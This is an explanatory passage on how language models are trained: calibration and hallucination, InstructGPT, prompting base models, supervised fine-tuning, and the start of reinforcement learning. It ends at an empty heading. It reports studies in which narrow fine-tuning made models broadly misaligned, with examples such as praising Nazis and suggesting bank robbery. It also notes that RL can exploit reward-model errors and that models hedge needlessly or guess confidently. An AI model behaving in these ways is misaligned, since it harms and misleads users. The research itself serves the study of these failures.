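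The bound is informative only if δ is small. Kalai and colleagues show that δ equals the slope of the pretraining loss when all the accepted texts become slightly more or less probable together. If δ were large, such an adjustment would lower the loss, so training tends to reduce δ. A small δ is a weak form of calibration. A weather forecaster is calibrated if, for example, it rains 30 percent of the time when they predict a 30 percent chance of rain. OpenAI found that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before RL and less so afterwards.

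A model can avoid errors by giving up calibration. One that always wrote "I don't know" would never state a falsehood, but would predict text very badly. Kalai and colleagues therefore reject the common claim that all language models must hallucinate, and limit their result to base models. In an earlier paper, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), Kalai and Vempala suggested that post-training reduces false statements but makes calibration worse.

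The theory also predicts how often errors occur for facts that follow no pattern. Alan Turing found that the share of observations seen exactly once in a sample estimates the chance that the next observation will be new. If 20 percent of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a calibrated base model should therefore get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong. The exact theorem subtracts correction terms, which come to 2 percentage points with 100 million training examples and 364 wrong dates for each person, leaving 18 percent. This prediction does not apply to facts that appear very often, such as Australia's capital, or to the many facts that can be inferred from related ones.

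Models also make errors because they receive text as tokens, such as "EEP" and "SEE", rather than as single letters. In ten trials, the chat model DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK". DeepSeek-R1, which reasons in writing, spelled the word out letter by letter and correctly counted one.

### Stopping, refusing and admitting ignorance

A base model stops writing when it generates the end marker, which comes at the end of each document in training. A quiz page rarely ends after one answer. If each answer has a one-in-ten chance of being the last on its page, a model that matches those odds will write ten answers on average. GPT-3's reply about the socks also had this fault, as it went on to ask and answer new questions.

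Similarly, a base model refuses a harmful request about as often as similar passages in its training text continue with a refusal. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues sent 200 harmful requests to the base model Llama-2-70b in a simple template, and ChatGPT scored the replies for safety from 1 to 5. The base model averaged 1.50, while Meta's chat version scored 5.00.

Admitting ignorance is harder to learn from text, because "I don't know" in a document reflects what its writer knew rather than what the model knows. The writer of an obituary knows when the person was born, so the best continuation after "was born on" is a date, even if that person's birth date was not in the model's training data. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

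DeepSeek-V3 still guessed after post-training, so something must preserve the habit. Kalai and colleagues blame the way developers grade models. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave partial credit. If a right answer earns 1 point and anything else earns 0, a guess can only help. A model that is 56 percent sure of "Canberra" can expect 0.56 points for giving that answer and none for abstaining. The researchers propose stating a confidence threshold in each question and setting the penalty for errors to match. For a threshold of 90 percent, the penalty is 9 points, and the same guess would have an expected score of 0.56 − 9 × 0.44, or about −3.4. The usual grading therefore favours guessing, but the researchers did not train a model under the new rules to test how much of the guessing in present models this explains.

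### InstructGPT as a test

If the training objective is the problem, training a model on what people want should help more than making it larger. Ouyang and colleagues tested this by training GPT-3 models of three sizes, from 1.3 billion to 175 billion parameters. About 40 contractors wrote example answers and ranked the models' outputs. Supervised fine-tuning used about 13,000 prompts, the reward model 33,000, and reinforcement learning another 31,000. Most of the prompts for the last two came from OpenAI's customers.

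The labellers then compared outputs on prompts from new customers, knowing only what the prompts revealed about them. They preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, and they preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 of the same size 85 percent of the time.

To see whether GPT-3 only needed a better prompt, two of the researchers each spent an hour looking for text that would make it follow instructions, and the team used the version that the reward model scored highest. This prompt raised GPT-3's share of wins against InstructGPT from 15 to 29 percent, so InstructGPT's outputs still won 71 percent of the time.

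Most of the test prompts came from people using earlier InstructGPT models, which could have put GPT-3 at a disadvantage, but the result was much the same on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3. Labellers who had produced none of the training data also preferred InstructGPT by similar margins.

InstructGPT reduced several of the faults described above. On TruthfulQA, it gave answers that were both truthful and informative about twice as often as GPT-3. In tasks such as summarising, where the output should contain only information from the prompt, it made something up 21 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent for GPT-3. Training the largest model with SFT and RL took 65 petaflop/s-days of computation, less than 2 percent of the 3,640 used to pretrain GPT-3. OpenAI concluded that this training mainly "unlocks" abilities that GPT-3 already had.

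InstructGPT still had other faults. It answered the question about socks by listing theories of why people should eat them. It often failed when an instruction contained several constraints, and it usually complied with harmful requests. When told to be as toxic as possible, it was much more toxic than GPT-3. It was no less biased than GPT-3 on two standard tests.

Human feedback probably made InstructGPT hedge unnecessarily at times. When asked what a fast cannonball would do to a pumpkin, it answered that nobody could accurately predict the result and listed relevant factors. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that it hedged because they had told labellers to reward humility about uncertain claims.

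### How far a prompt can go

The comparison with GPT-3 may understate what prompting can do. If a base model continues whatever document it receives, a developer can give it the beginning of a document in which an assistant answers well. Marks and colleagues describe an early use of this method, from 2021, in which Askell and colleagues placed fourteen conversations with a helpful assistant before the user's request. The base model then wrote the assistant's next turn, still just by predicting text and with no change to its parameters.

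Lin, Ravichander and colleagues needed less. Their method, URIAL, uses a description of a helpful and harmless assistant followed by three example exchanges, 1,011 tokens in all. They tested it on 1,000 requests and had OpenAI's models score the replies from 1 to 5 on six qualities, including helpfulness, factuality and safety. The averages were:

| Base model | Simple template | URIAL prompt | Post-trained version |
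|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Llama-2-70b | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 |
| Mistral-7b | not reported | 4.63 | 4.44 |

With this prompt, two of the three base models scored higher than the versions their own developers had post-trained. Safety scores improved most: Llama-2-70b's rose from 1.50 to 4.96, and it reached 4.88 even when the only example was a harmless one about renewable energy. The base model could evidently write a refusal once the description of the assistant made one likely.

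Much of the improvement was stylistic. The researchers wrote their example answers in ChatGPT's style, with a friendly opening, a numbered list and a summary. When they gave Llama-2-7b plain example answers and no description of an assistant, it averaged only 3.18. Human judges agreed with the automatic scores in 88 percent of paired comparisons, although the grader came from the same company as ChatGPT and might be expected to favour its style. The open models, with or without URIAL, were weak at mathematics and coding, and the researchers say that models may still need further training for such tasks.

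Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) later found a larger gap between prompted base models and fine-tuned ones. In *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, they tested URIAL on MT-Bench, an established set of conversational tasks. The prompted base models did worse, especially when the base model was capable. Adding carefully chosen examples narrowed the gap but did not close it. The results also depended heavily on the settings used to sample tokens from the model, which makes any single comparison of this kind less certain.

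Two comparisons on narrower tasks also favour post-training. *Seeing the Unseen* (2026) gave base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama, Mistral and Qwen models 32 labelled examples each and asked them to detect illicit advertising. The tuned version did better in all three families. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) trained a one-billion-parameter model and tested it on school mathematics at many points during pretraining. The base model could not reliably follow an instruction to answer, so they had to put eight worked examples before each problem. After post-training, the model needed none. The pretraining text had included a collection of instructions with answers, but for a model this small that exposure was not enough to make it follow instructions reliably.

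Larger base models may have seen much more of it, because some developers add such data in midtraining. Even when developers add none, web pages now contain many conversations with chatbots. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) notes that nobody can rule out that recent base models such as Llama were trained on other models' output. It treats OpenAI's older davinci-002 as relatively clean, and compares it to steel made before the first nuclear tests, which is free of fallout.

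Chat transcripts in the training text make a pretrained model more likely to answer a question presented in chat format. In these transcripts, an answer nearly always follows the markers that open an assistant's turn, so the model will rarely continue with another question. A recent base model that behaves like an assistant when prompted may be imitating assistants that other companies made with SFT and RL, which makes it weaker evidence of what ordinary text alone can teach. GPT-3 is better evidence, though it is far less capable than current models.

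### Whose expectations

InstructGPT succeeded with a particular group of people. The labellers were mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia, and they followed instructions written by OpenAI's researchers. Many of the customers came from a waiting list that began with OpenAI's own employees. The labellers also had to guess a customer's aims from the prompt alone, and those aims can differ from the aims of the people who use the customer's product. For example, a company might want a chatbot that keeps people online for as long as possible.

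Even within this group, two labellers agreed on which output was better only about 73 percent of the time. If every comparison were equally hard and each labeller sided with the majority with the same probability a, independently of the others, then a² + (1 − a)² = 0.73, which makes a about 0.84. A model that always gave the majority's choice would then still go against a labeller's preference in about one comparison in six. Most comparisons had only one labeller because of cost, so the data seldom show where labellers disagree.

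The instructions to labellers also changed. Labellers put helpfulness to the user first during training, but in the final evaluation they prioritised truthfulness and harmlessness, the criteria Ouyang and colleagues say they really cared about. A reply that complied with a dangerous request could therefore count as good in training and bad in the evaluation.

Social scientists who use models to simulate people need a model that reproduces human choices, including poor ones, rather than one that answers as an assistant. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) found that base models predicted human behaviour better than their post-trained versions in almost every direct comparison. The average differences were small, with effect sizes of 0.11 for instruction-tuned models and 0.14 for reasoning models, but the gap grew across successive generations of Qwen. *Alignment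 Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026) also reports that base models were better at predicting the decision that follows a dialogue. Its main comparison used the prompt format suited to each type of model, with plain text for base models and the usual chat format for post-trained models.

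## Supervised fine-tuning: learning from example answers

Supervised fine-tuning uses the same loss as pretraining, but on answers that somebody chose for the model to imitate.

### One training step

Developers first put each pair into a chat format, a fixed layout with special marker tokens. For the Australia example, the training text would consist of a marker that opens the user's turn, the question, a marker that opens the assistant's turn, the word "Canberra", and a marker that ends the turn. The model receives all of this as input, but the loss usually counts only the answer and the end marker. Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, give the loss for one example as

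L = −Σ ln p(y_t | x, y₁ … y_{t−1})

where x is the prompt, y_t is token t of the answer, and the sum runs over the answer's tokens. Because the prompt's tokens are not in the sum, the model gets no training in writing users' questions.

The base model gave "Canberra" a probability of 0.25, so the loss is 1.39 nats. With the four logits as the parameters and a learning rate of 1, as before, one step raises the logit for "Canberra" by 1 − 0.25 = 0.75 and lowers each of the others by its own probability:

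| Continuation | Probability before | Change in logit | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Canberra" | 0.25 | +0.75 | 0.49 |
| Another quiz question | 0.40 | −0.40 | 0.25 |
| "Sydney" | 0.20 | −0.20 | 0.15 |
| Unrelated chatter | 0.15 | −0.15 | 0.12 |

The base model's chance of giving no answer falls from 0.55 to 0.36, and when it does answer, it names Canberra 76 percent of the time, up from 56 percent. The next step pushes "Canberra" up by only 0.51, which brings its probability to 0.66.

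The downward pushes depend only on how probable each continuation was. The quiz question loses twice as much as "Sydney", although only "Sydney" would mislead somebody. An equally good answer with different wording, such as "It's Canberra", would also lose probability. SFT marks an answer as bad only by leaving it out, and it can't indicate that one omitted answer is worse than another. Like pretraining, it also trains the model to reproduce the writers' mistakes as often as they make them.

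Some newer methods supply the missing information. Yu and colleagues, for example, describe RIFT, which gives correct reasoning a fixed positive reward and incorrect reasoning a fixed negative one.

### What the examples teach first

Every example answer follows the same marker, comes from the same role and finishes with the same end marker. Thousands of gradient steps therefore push the model towards the same role and format, while a particular fact may appear in only one example. This would explain why models pick up the assistant's role and format quickly. For example, they learn to stop after one answer because the end marker comes directly after it in SFT data, whereas on a quiz page it may come many answers later. Models also pick up a tone this way if the example writers share one. To teach refusal, developers include harmful requests with refusals as the answers.

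Becker, Kemmler and colleagues add in *Stick to What You Know* (2026) that SFT teaches a model when to answer, how much detail to give and how confidently to present a claim. SFT does not require many examples. Jiang and colleagues cite LIMA, a 2023 model fine-tuned on only 1,000.

In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) show the difference in speed. They fine-tuned small open models on 8,000 factual questions that the base model always answered correctly when prompted with examples, and 8,000 that it never answered correctly. Within one or two epochs (passes through the data), the models had learned the question-and-answer format and got nearly all of the first group right, but they took longer to learn the new facts.

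Kaplan and colleagues also separated the two kinds of learning by training only some of a model's layers. A language model alternates between attention layers, which carry information from one position in the text to another, and feed-forward layers, which process each position by itself. When the researchers trained only the attention layers of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, it answered 95 percent of the familiar training questions correctly but learned only 1 percent of the new facts. When they trained all the layers, it answered 99 percent of the familiar questions correctly and learned 95 percent of the new facts.

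### Errors that build on errors

Suppose that each token a fine-tuned model writes has an independent 0.1 percent chance of differing from what the example writer would have written. The chance of at least one difference in 1,000 tokens is then 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63 percent. Many differences are harmless, such as synonyms. But after a real mistake, the model has to continue from text unlike anything in its example answers. During SFT, the text before each token always comes from the example. *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority* (2026) argues that this treats all earlier steps as correct, so the model never learns to recover from failure.

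Robotics researchers had studied the same problem in programs that learn by copying an expert. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved a bound on how much damage it can do. Let J(π) be the expected total cost when the learner π carries out a task of T steps, with a cost between 0 and 1 at each step, and let J(π*) be the expert's cost. If the learner disagrees with the expert at a rate of ε in the situations that the expert meets, then

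J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

Over T steps, the chance that the learner leaves the expert's path is at most Tε. Once it has left, it may be in situations that no demonstration covered, where it can incur the maximum loss of 1 per step, for a total of up to T. Multiplying this total by the probability Tε gives T²ε. With T = 1,000 and ε = 0.001, the bound is 1,000, so it does not rule out failure at every step.

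The bound describes the worst case, but some tasks come close to it. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites a formula by Kääriäinen for the expected number of mistakes in one sequence-prediction problem. For the same T and ε, the formula gives about 284 mistakes, whereas 1,000 separate predictions would produce one on average. An example is a program that has to keep repeating a 0 or a 1 and does so by copying its last output. After one copying error, every later output is wrong until the program makes another.

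Their remedy, DAgger, lets the learner act, asks the expert what it would have done in each situation the learner reached, and adds those answers to the training data. If the expert could undo any mistake at an extra cost of at most u, the bound falls to uTε, where ε is now the error rate in the learner's own situations. With u = 5 and the same figures, the bound is 5 instead of 1,000.

Language models have a version of this called on-policy distillation. As *Train Where the Quantized Model Goes* (2026) describes it, the student model writes an answer, and a teacher model supplies the targets for each next token. Alternatively, the example answers can include recoveries from mistakes. In *Backtracking When It Strays* (2026), the examples keep the student's flawed steps, add a word such as "However", and continue with the teacher's correction.

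Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, measured how much a model's own mistakes affect what it writes next. They gave models a dictionary of common words, each with a number. At each turn, the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right, but within 15 turns even the best of the first group tested, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs.

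The researchers then rewrote the earlier turns so that a chosen share of the model's past answers were wrong. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the model was at turn 100. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect after an error-free history, but past errors still made them less accurate. This resembles the way a base model continues a badly spelled question with a wrong answer, because in both cases earlier mistakes are evidence that more will follow.

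Qwen3 models that had learned through RL to reason before answering were unaffected even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that RL may have directed these models towards succeeding at the task and away from continuing the pattern. But the experiment does not show that RL was responsible, because the reasoning models also worked out each turn afresh, without their earlier reasoning in view, and removing the history helped ordinary models too. The ordinary models may also have had training other than SFT.

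There is also a theoretical argument that the quadratic bound is too pessimistic for SFT. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) analysed imitation with the logarithmic loss, which SFT uses, instead of a count of errors. If the expert always does the same thing in the same situation, and the learner uses the same parameters at every step and can represent the expert's behaviour, the bound on how much worse the learner does than the expert grows only in proportion to T. Without further assumptions, asking the expert for corrections cannot improve on that. But people vary their answers, and with such experts the quadratic growth can be unavoidable unless mistakes are recoverable. In the paper's small test on text generation, length made little difference.

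Recent work also gives some support to plain imitation. *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* (2026) reports that well-tuned training on teacher-written answers could transfer the skills of several specialist models to one student about as well as on-policy distillation. Errors can compound in long tasks, but how serious this is depends on whether the model can recover from them, not just on the length of the answer.

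### Facts the model does not have

Suppose an example answer gives the birthday of an obscure composer, and the base model has no information about it. The model assigns each date a probability of 1/365, so the loss on the date is 5.9 nats, and training pushes the model towards that date almost as strongly as it can. The developer wants the model to learn how to answer a question about a composer, but the step may also teach it to state a date confidently when it has no information about the date.

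Gekhman, Yona and colleagues tested this with PaLM 2-S, a Google base model, in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024). To find out which facts the model had already learned, they asked it each question using ten different prompts, and took its most likely answer and 16 randomly sampled ones for each prompt. They counted a fact as unknown if none of these answers was right. They then built training sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts.

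The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. If training stopped when accuracy on separate development questions peaked, after 5 to 10 epochs, the unknown examples did almost no harm, because the model had not yet learned most of them. After 50 epochs, it had learned them all and had become worse at questions outside the training set. A simple equation fitted the results well:

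accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × (share of examples known and learned) − 8.3 × (share unknown and learned)

In the extreme case, the training set contained only unknown facts. Between the early stopping point and the end of training, accuracy on new questions fell from 37.5 to 25.8 percent. On questions that the base model had always answered correctly, it fell from 95.6 to 55.8 percent.

Kaplan and colleagues found the same pattern in 2026 with Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1. Accuracy on familiar questions outside the training set peaked at 93 percent once the model had learned the format, then fell by about 15 percentage points as it learned the new facts. Accuracy did not fall when the training set contained no new facts.

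They also tested explanations, including that SFT teaches a habit of answering regardless of knowledge and that new facts use up limited room in the model. If either were right, any large set of new facts should cause damage. The researchers invented places and taught the model which country each was in. Realistic names such as "Bergadena" caused errors about real cities such as Milan, but random identifiers caused almost none, even with a million new facts. New facts appear to mainly disturb old ones that the model represents similarly. Adding a penalty for drifting from an earlier copy of the model reduced the loss from 15 points to about 2, and the model still learned nearly as many new facts.

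Those results concern facts that the model had and then lost. Becker and colleagues studied how a model handles unfamiliar subjects, using 3,468 example answers from Open Assistant, a crowd-sourced collection. They split each answer into separate claims and tested whether the base model, Qwen3-4B, could recall each one. Another model then removed the claims that Qwen3-4B could not recall and rewrote the answer, or replaced it with a refusal if too little was left. About 79 percent of the claims that depended on knowledge remained.

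| Training answers | Supported claims, varied subjects | Supported claims, biographies | Biographies refused, of 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.6% | 36.0% | 4 |
| Low-confidence claims cut | 81.2% | 45.1% | 3 |
| Unrecalled claims removed | 84.2% | 56.2% | 252 |

The percentages cover only the questions the model answered, so refusing hard ones raises them. The last model also gave about half as many correct claims in its biographies, 2,561 instead of 5,061. But the middle row, from an older method that cuts claims the model assigns a low probability, shows a gain with almost no refusals. Removing claims the model cannot support therefore seems to reduce made-up claims even when the model still answers.

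### Narrow examples with broad effects

Example answers on one subject can change a model's answers on others. The best-known case is emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues reported in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model, on 6,000 requests for Python code, each with an answer that contained a security flaw and no warning about it. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) lists praise for Nazis and dangerous medical advice among these answers.

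This happened in 20 percent of answers to eight questions that the researchers picked for showing interesting behaviour. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that the rate was 6 percent on 48 questions fixed in advance. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that the effects were strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

Betley and colleagues ran two controls. In one, the answers contained secure code. In the other, the answers contained the same insecure code, but the user asked for it, for example to teach a security class. Neither control produced broad misalignment. The second is more informative because it changed only the requests.

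Marks and colleagues explain the difference by asking what sort of character would give such an answer. A programmer who adds a flaw to someone's code unasked is probably careless or malicious, whereas one who adds it on request is being helpful. On this account, the gradient step makes the assistant more like whichever character fits the example.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) reproduced the effect and extended it to incorrect advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. After training on bad car advice, GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank, among other things, when asked for ways to make money quickly. Training on correct advice in the same fields did not cause misalignment. The researchers also found a pattern of internal activity, which they call a "toxic persona", that grew stronger in the misaligned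 models. Adding this pattern to the original GPT-4o caused misalignment, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed their misalignment.

Another possibility is that any damaging fine-tuning weakens earlier safety training. Schreiber and Goldstein found that models with better initial behaviour deteriorated more, which fits that idea. But Wang and colleagues saw similar misalignment in a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training, so weakened safety training cannot be the whole explanation.

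Fine-tuning on insecure code makes only some models misaligned. Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 open models on insecure code, twice each. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, both with more than 200 billion parameters, became misaligned both times, and three others did in one of their two runs. Misalignment usually appeared late in training. In five of the seven affected runs, stopping early avoided it while keeping at least 90 percent of what the model had learned about the coding task.

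Other subjects can have a stronger effect than code. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports misaligned answers to 27 percent of unrelated prompts after training on medical examples, 35 percent after finance and 27 percent after sports. Each study uses its own questions and grading, so the rates are only roughly comparable.

Ordinary examples seem to counteract harmful ones. *Activation Oracles* (2025) mixed bad advice with an equal amount of normal chat data, and only one of six small models became clearly misaligned. Wang and colleagues used 200 benign examples to reverse the misalignment caused by training on insecure code.

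Dubiński and colleagues found that such models may only look repaired. They trained GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and benign chat. On ordinary prompts, fewer than 0.4 percent of answers were misaligned, even when insecure code made up 90 percent of the mixture. But when they told the model to format its answer as a Python string, which resembles the training examples, 22 percent of answers were misaligned with insecure code making up only 20 percent of the mixture. Benign training after the insecure code worked better, and 10,000 benign examples reduced the rate under the same instruction to 0.4 percent.

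They also retested the control in which the user asks for insecure code. GPT-4.1 models trained on it behaved well on ordinary prompts, but when the question came with a similar note about preparing materials for a class, 7.1 percent of their answers were misaligned, compared with 0.3 percent for GPT-4o. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero. The request changes what the model learns from the code, but in some models it may also link the bad behaviour to similar prompts.

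### When another model writes the answers

Yu and colleagues report that worked reasoning for SFT typically comes from stronger models or automated pipelines rather than from contractors like those who wrote InstructGPT's example answers. Such text is cheap and can also be easier to learn from. They cite a study in which reasoning paraphrased by a model, even when it contained errors, could work better than examples people had constructed.

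A student model can pick up harmful habits from its teacher. Schreiber and Goldstein cite work by Cloud and colleagues showing that misalignment can spread between models in this way. A stronger teacher also tends to have more facts than its student, so its answers are likely to contain claims that the student cannot support. Becker and colleagues also trained the same small base model on the much larger Tülu 3 set. Only 34 percent of the claims in its biographies had support, slightly fewer than with the crowd-sourced answers.

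One response is to choose or rewrite answers so they are closer to what the student would have written. Yu and colleagues describe some methods that train a model on its own correct answers, and others that pick the teacher answer to which the student assigns the highest probability.

Dubiński and colleagues compared training a model on its own text with training it on another model's. They collected 6,000 trivia questions with confidently wrong answers from each of GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-32B, under an instruction to answer trivia incorrectly. They then fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on each set and asked it unrelated questions under the same instruction. It gave misaligned answers 11.6 percent of the time after training on its own text and 21.6 percent after training on Qwen's. In a similar test, DeepSeek-V3.1 also gave fewer misaligned answers after training on its own text, but Qwen3-32B did not.

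A model's own answers can also contain errors. Becker and colleagues tested FLAME, a method that replaces the example answers to factual questions with the base model's attempts. The share of supported claims fell slightly, from 76.6 to 73.0 percent on varied subjects and from 36.0 to 34.0 percent in biographies. When they checked the base model's attempts against Wikipedia and kept only the supported claims, the figures rose to 80.1 and 42.3 percent.

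## Reinforcement learning: learning from scored answers

Reinforcement learning also trains a model on its own answers, but a score determines whether each answer becomes more or less likely. Nobody has to write a good answer, as long as there is some way to tell good answers from bad ones.

### One round of training

Suppose the base model from the Australia example answers the question eight times. It writes "Canberra" twice, another quiz question three times, "Sydney" twice and unrelated chatter once. A program gives 1 to each "Canberra" and 0 to everything else. A gradient step then makes answers that scored above a baseline, here the average score of 0.25, more likely and those that scored below it less likely. The updated model writes the answers for the next round. This training is called on-policy because the model always learns from text it has just written.

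The amount by which an answer beats the baseline is its advantage. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR* (2025) describes as the workhorse of RL for reasoning, also divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores:

A_i = (r_i − mean of r) / (standard deviation of r)

where r_i is the score of answer i. The standard deviation here is √(0.25 × 0.75), or 0.433. Each right answer therefore gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58.

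If all eight answers are wrong, or all eight are right, every score equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. With a 0.25 chance of success on each attempt, all eight fail in 0.75⁸, or 10 percent, of groups.

Real training sets contain many harder questions. In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems with eight answers to each. About 39,000 of the 138,000 answers (28 percent) were correct, but they came from only about 10,000 of the roughly 17,000 problems. The other problems had no correct answers and so gave no signal.

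### From scores to a gradient

The aim is to raise the average reward, J = Σ p(y) r(y), where the sum runs over every possible answer y. Its gradient is Σ r(y) ∇p(y), but nobody can list every possible answer. The solution is to use the fact that the slope of ln p is the slope of p divided by p, so ∇p = p ∇ln p. This gives

∇J = Σ p(y) r(y) ∇ln p(y)

which is the average of r(y) ∇ln p(y) over answers sampled from the model. A handful of samples is enough to estimate it. This is the policy gradient. The formula needs only the value of the reward and never its slope, so the reward can come from a program that just returns pass or fail.

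Subtracting a baseline b from every reward reduces the noise in the gradient without changing its average. The average is unchanged because the subtracted term is Σ p(y) b ∇ln p(y) = b ∇Σ p(y), which is zero since the probabilities always add up to 1. If rewards were 10 for wrong answers and 11 for right ones, then without a baseline each update would strongly raise the probability of whichever answer was sampled, and the small difference between right and wrong answers would show only after many samples.

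With the four logits as the parameters and a learning rate of 1, as in the earlier examples, one step on the eight answers has this effect:

| Continuation | Times sampled | Advantage | Change in logit | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Canberra" | 2 | +1.73 | +0.43 | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| Another quiz question | 3 | −0.58 | −0.22 | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| "Sydney" | 2 | −0.58 | −0.14 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
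| Unrelated chatter | 1 | −0.58 | −0.07 | 0.15 | 0.14 |

Each logit changes by the advantage times the number of samples, divided by eight. The terms involving the other probabilities cancel because the advantages add up to zero. Another group of eight would give somewhat different changes.

A real answer has many tokens, and GRPO gives all of them the same advantage. If a correct solution contains a mistake, the update makes that mistake more likely too. Training reinforces useful steps more than useless ones only because they appear more often in correct answers, and it takes many samples for this difference to show. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the method used for InstructGPT, instead trains an extra model to predict the eventual reward from each point in the answer, so every token has its own baseline. This extra model is usually about as large as the model being trained, so GRPO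 saves memory and computation by doing without it.

Developers often take several gradient steps on one batch of answers. After the first step, the answers come from a slightly outdated version of the model. PPO and GRPO correct for this by multiplying each advantage by the ratio of the token's new probability to its old one. They also stop pushing a token's probability further once this ratio has moved too far in the intended direction. With a limit of 20 percent, further steps on the same batch would no longer push up the probability of "Canberra" once it had passed 0.30.

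Dividing by the standard deviation also favours questions with lopsided results. If only one answer in eight is right, its advantage is 2.65, whereas if four are right, each has an advantage of 1. Lambert notes that some researchers leave out the division for this reason, but the model then learns less from hard questions where only a few attempts succeed, and those may be the most valuable.

### Rewards from comparisons

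People can often tell which of two answers is better even when they can't define a good answer. Lambert gives an example of two explanations of the moon landing for a six-year-old. One begins "The Apollo program culminated in a successful lunar landing in 1969", and the other begins by saying that people built a special rocket. A labeller can quickly pick the simpler one, but a general rule for what suits a six-year-old would be hard to write.

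A reward model turns such choices into scores. Developers usually make one from a language model by adding a layer that outputs a single number, r, for a prompt and an answer. The Bradley–Terry formula converts the scores of answers A and B into the probability that a person prefers A:

P(A preferred to B) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50 percent probability of being preferred. A lead of 1 raises the higher-scoring answer's probability to 73 percent, and a lead of 2 raises it to 88 percent. Training minimises −ln P, where P is the predicted probability of the labeller's choice. If "Canberra" leads "Sydney" by 2, the loss is 0.13 when the labeller chose "Canberra" and 2.13 when the labeller chose "Sydney". In the second case, the gradient step narrows the lead. Only differences between scores matter, so adding 5 to every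 score would not change the probabilities or the loss.

This kind of reward can influence tone, tact, clarity and how well an answer fits what the user meant. But the reward model also learns labellers' mistakes and biases, and RL can train the language model to exploit the reward model's errors.

Another language model can make the comparisons instead of people. According to Lambert, one human comparison costs a dollar or more, and an AI comparison costs less than a cent. As a rule of thumb, human judgements are noisy but have little systematic bias, while AI judgements are consistent but more biased.

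*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues at DeepSeek, 2025) describes a reward model for helpfulness trained on 66,000 comparisons made by DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek-V3 judged each pair of answers four times, with their order randomised, and the researchers kept only pairs with a clear difference. They also kept the preferred and rejected answers about equal in length overall, so that the reward model would not simply learn to favour longer answers. They trained a separate reward model for safety on 106,000 prompts with answers labelled safe or unsafe rather than compared in pairs.

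### Rewards from rubrics and programs

A rubric lists the criteria a language model uses to grade answers to a particular prompt. Lambert reproduces one for a request to suggest five obscure artefacts for a museum exhibition. Its hard rules include naming exactly five artefacts, each from a different culture and period, and its softer principles include using engaging language and leaving out needless detail. Language models often write the rubrics too. One set of instructions for writing rubrics for science questions specifies 7 to 20 criteria, with weights of up to 5 for what a good answer contains and −1 or −2 for common mistakes.

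Rubrics extend RL to long, open-ended work such as research reports and scientific explanations, where no single answer is correct but a grader can check many requirements one by one. They are less useful for qualities that are hard to write as criteria. The scores also depend on the grader's judgement, and Lambert cites studies in which language models graded inconsistently and favoured their own answers.

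A program can score answers to some tasks. If the task is to add up the primes below 20, the program extracts the final number from the answer and compares it with 77. If the task is to write a function that computes Fibonacci numbers, the program runs the function and checks, for example, that it returns 55 for the tenth. The reward is usually 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise, though some developers give partial credit. An AI agent may make many tool calls before it receives a score for the finished task. Developers usually exclude the tools' outputs from the loss, because the model did not write them.

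This kind of checker scores only the result, not how the model reached it, so RL can produce methods that nobody demonstrated. If going back over earlier steps leads to more right answers, the model will do it more often. But a right answer reached by faulty reasoning also gets full marks, and tone and readability don't change the score unless they affect the result. Developers can add separate rewards for them. For DeepSeek-R1, Guo and colleagues added a reward that increased with the share of words in the reasoning that were in the target language. This slightly reduced performance but made the reasoning easier to read.

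### The KL penalty

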